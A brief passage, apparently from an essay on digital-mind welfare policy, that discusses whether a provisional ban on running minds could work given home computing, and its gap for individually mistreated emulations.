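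A provisional ban would not have to hold forever, either. If its exit conditions were met within ten years, home computers that could run minds would matter only if they existed by then.

This reply is weakest for the minds Saad would prioritize, those most vulnerable to severe mistreatment. A regime that covered 99% of the world's computing could prevent almost all careless treatment of agents by companies and still miss nearly everyone who keeps a single emulated prisoner at home.
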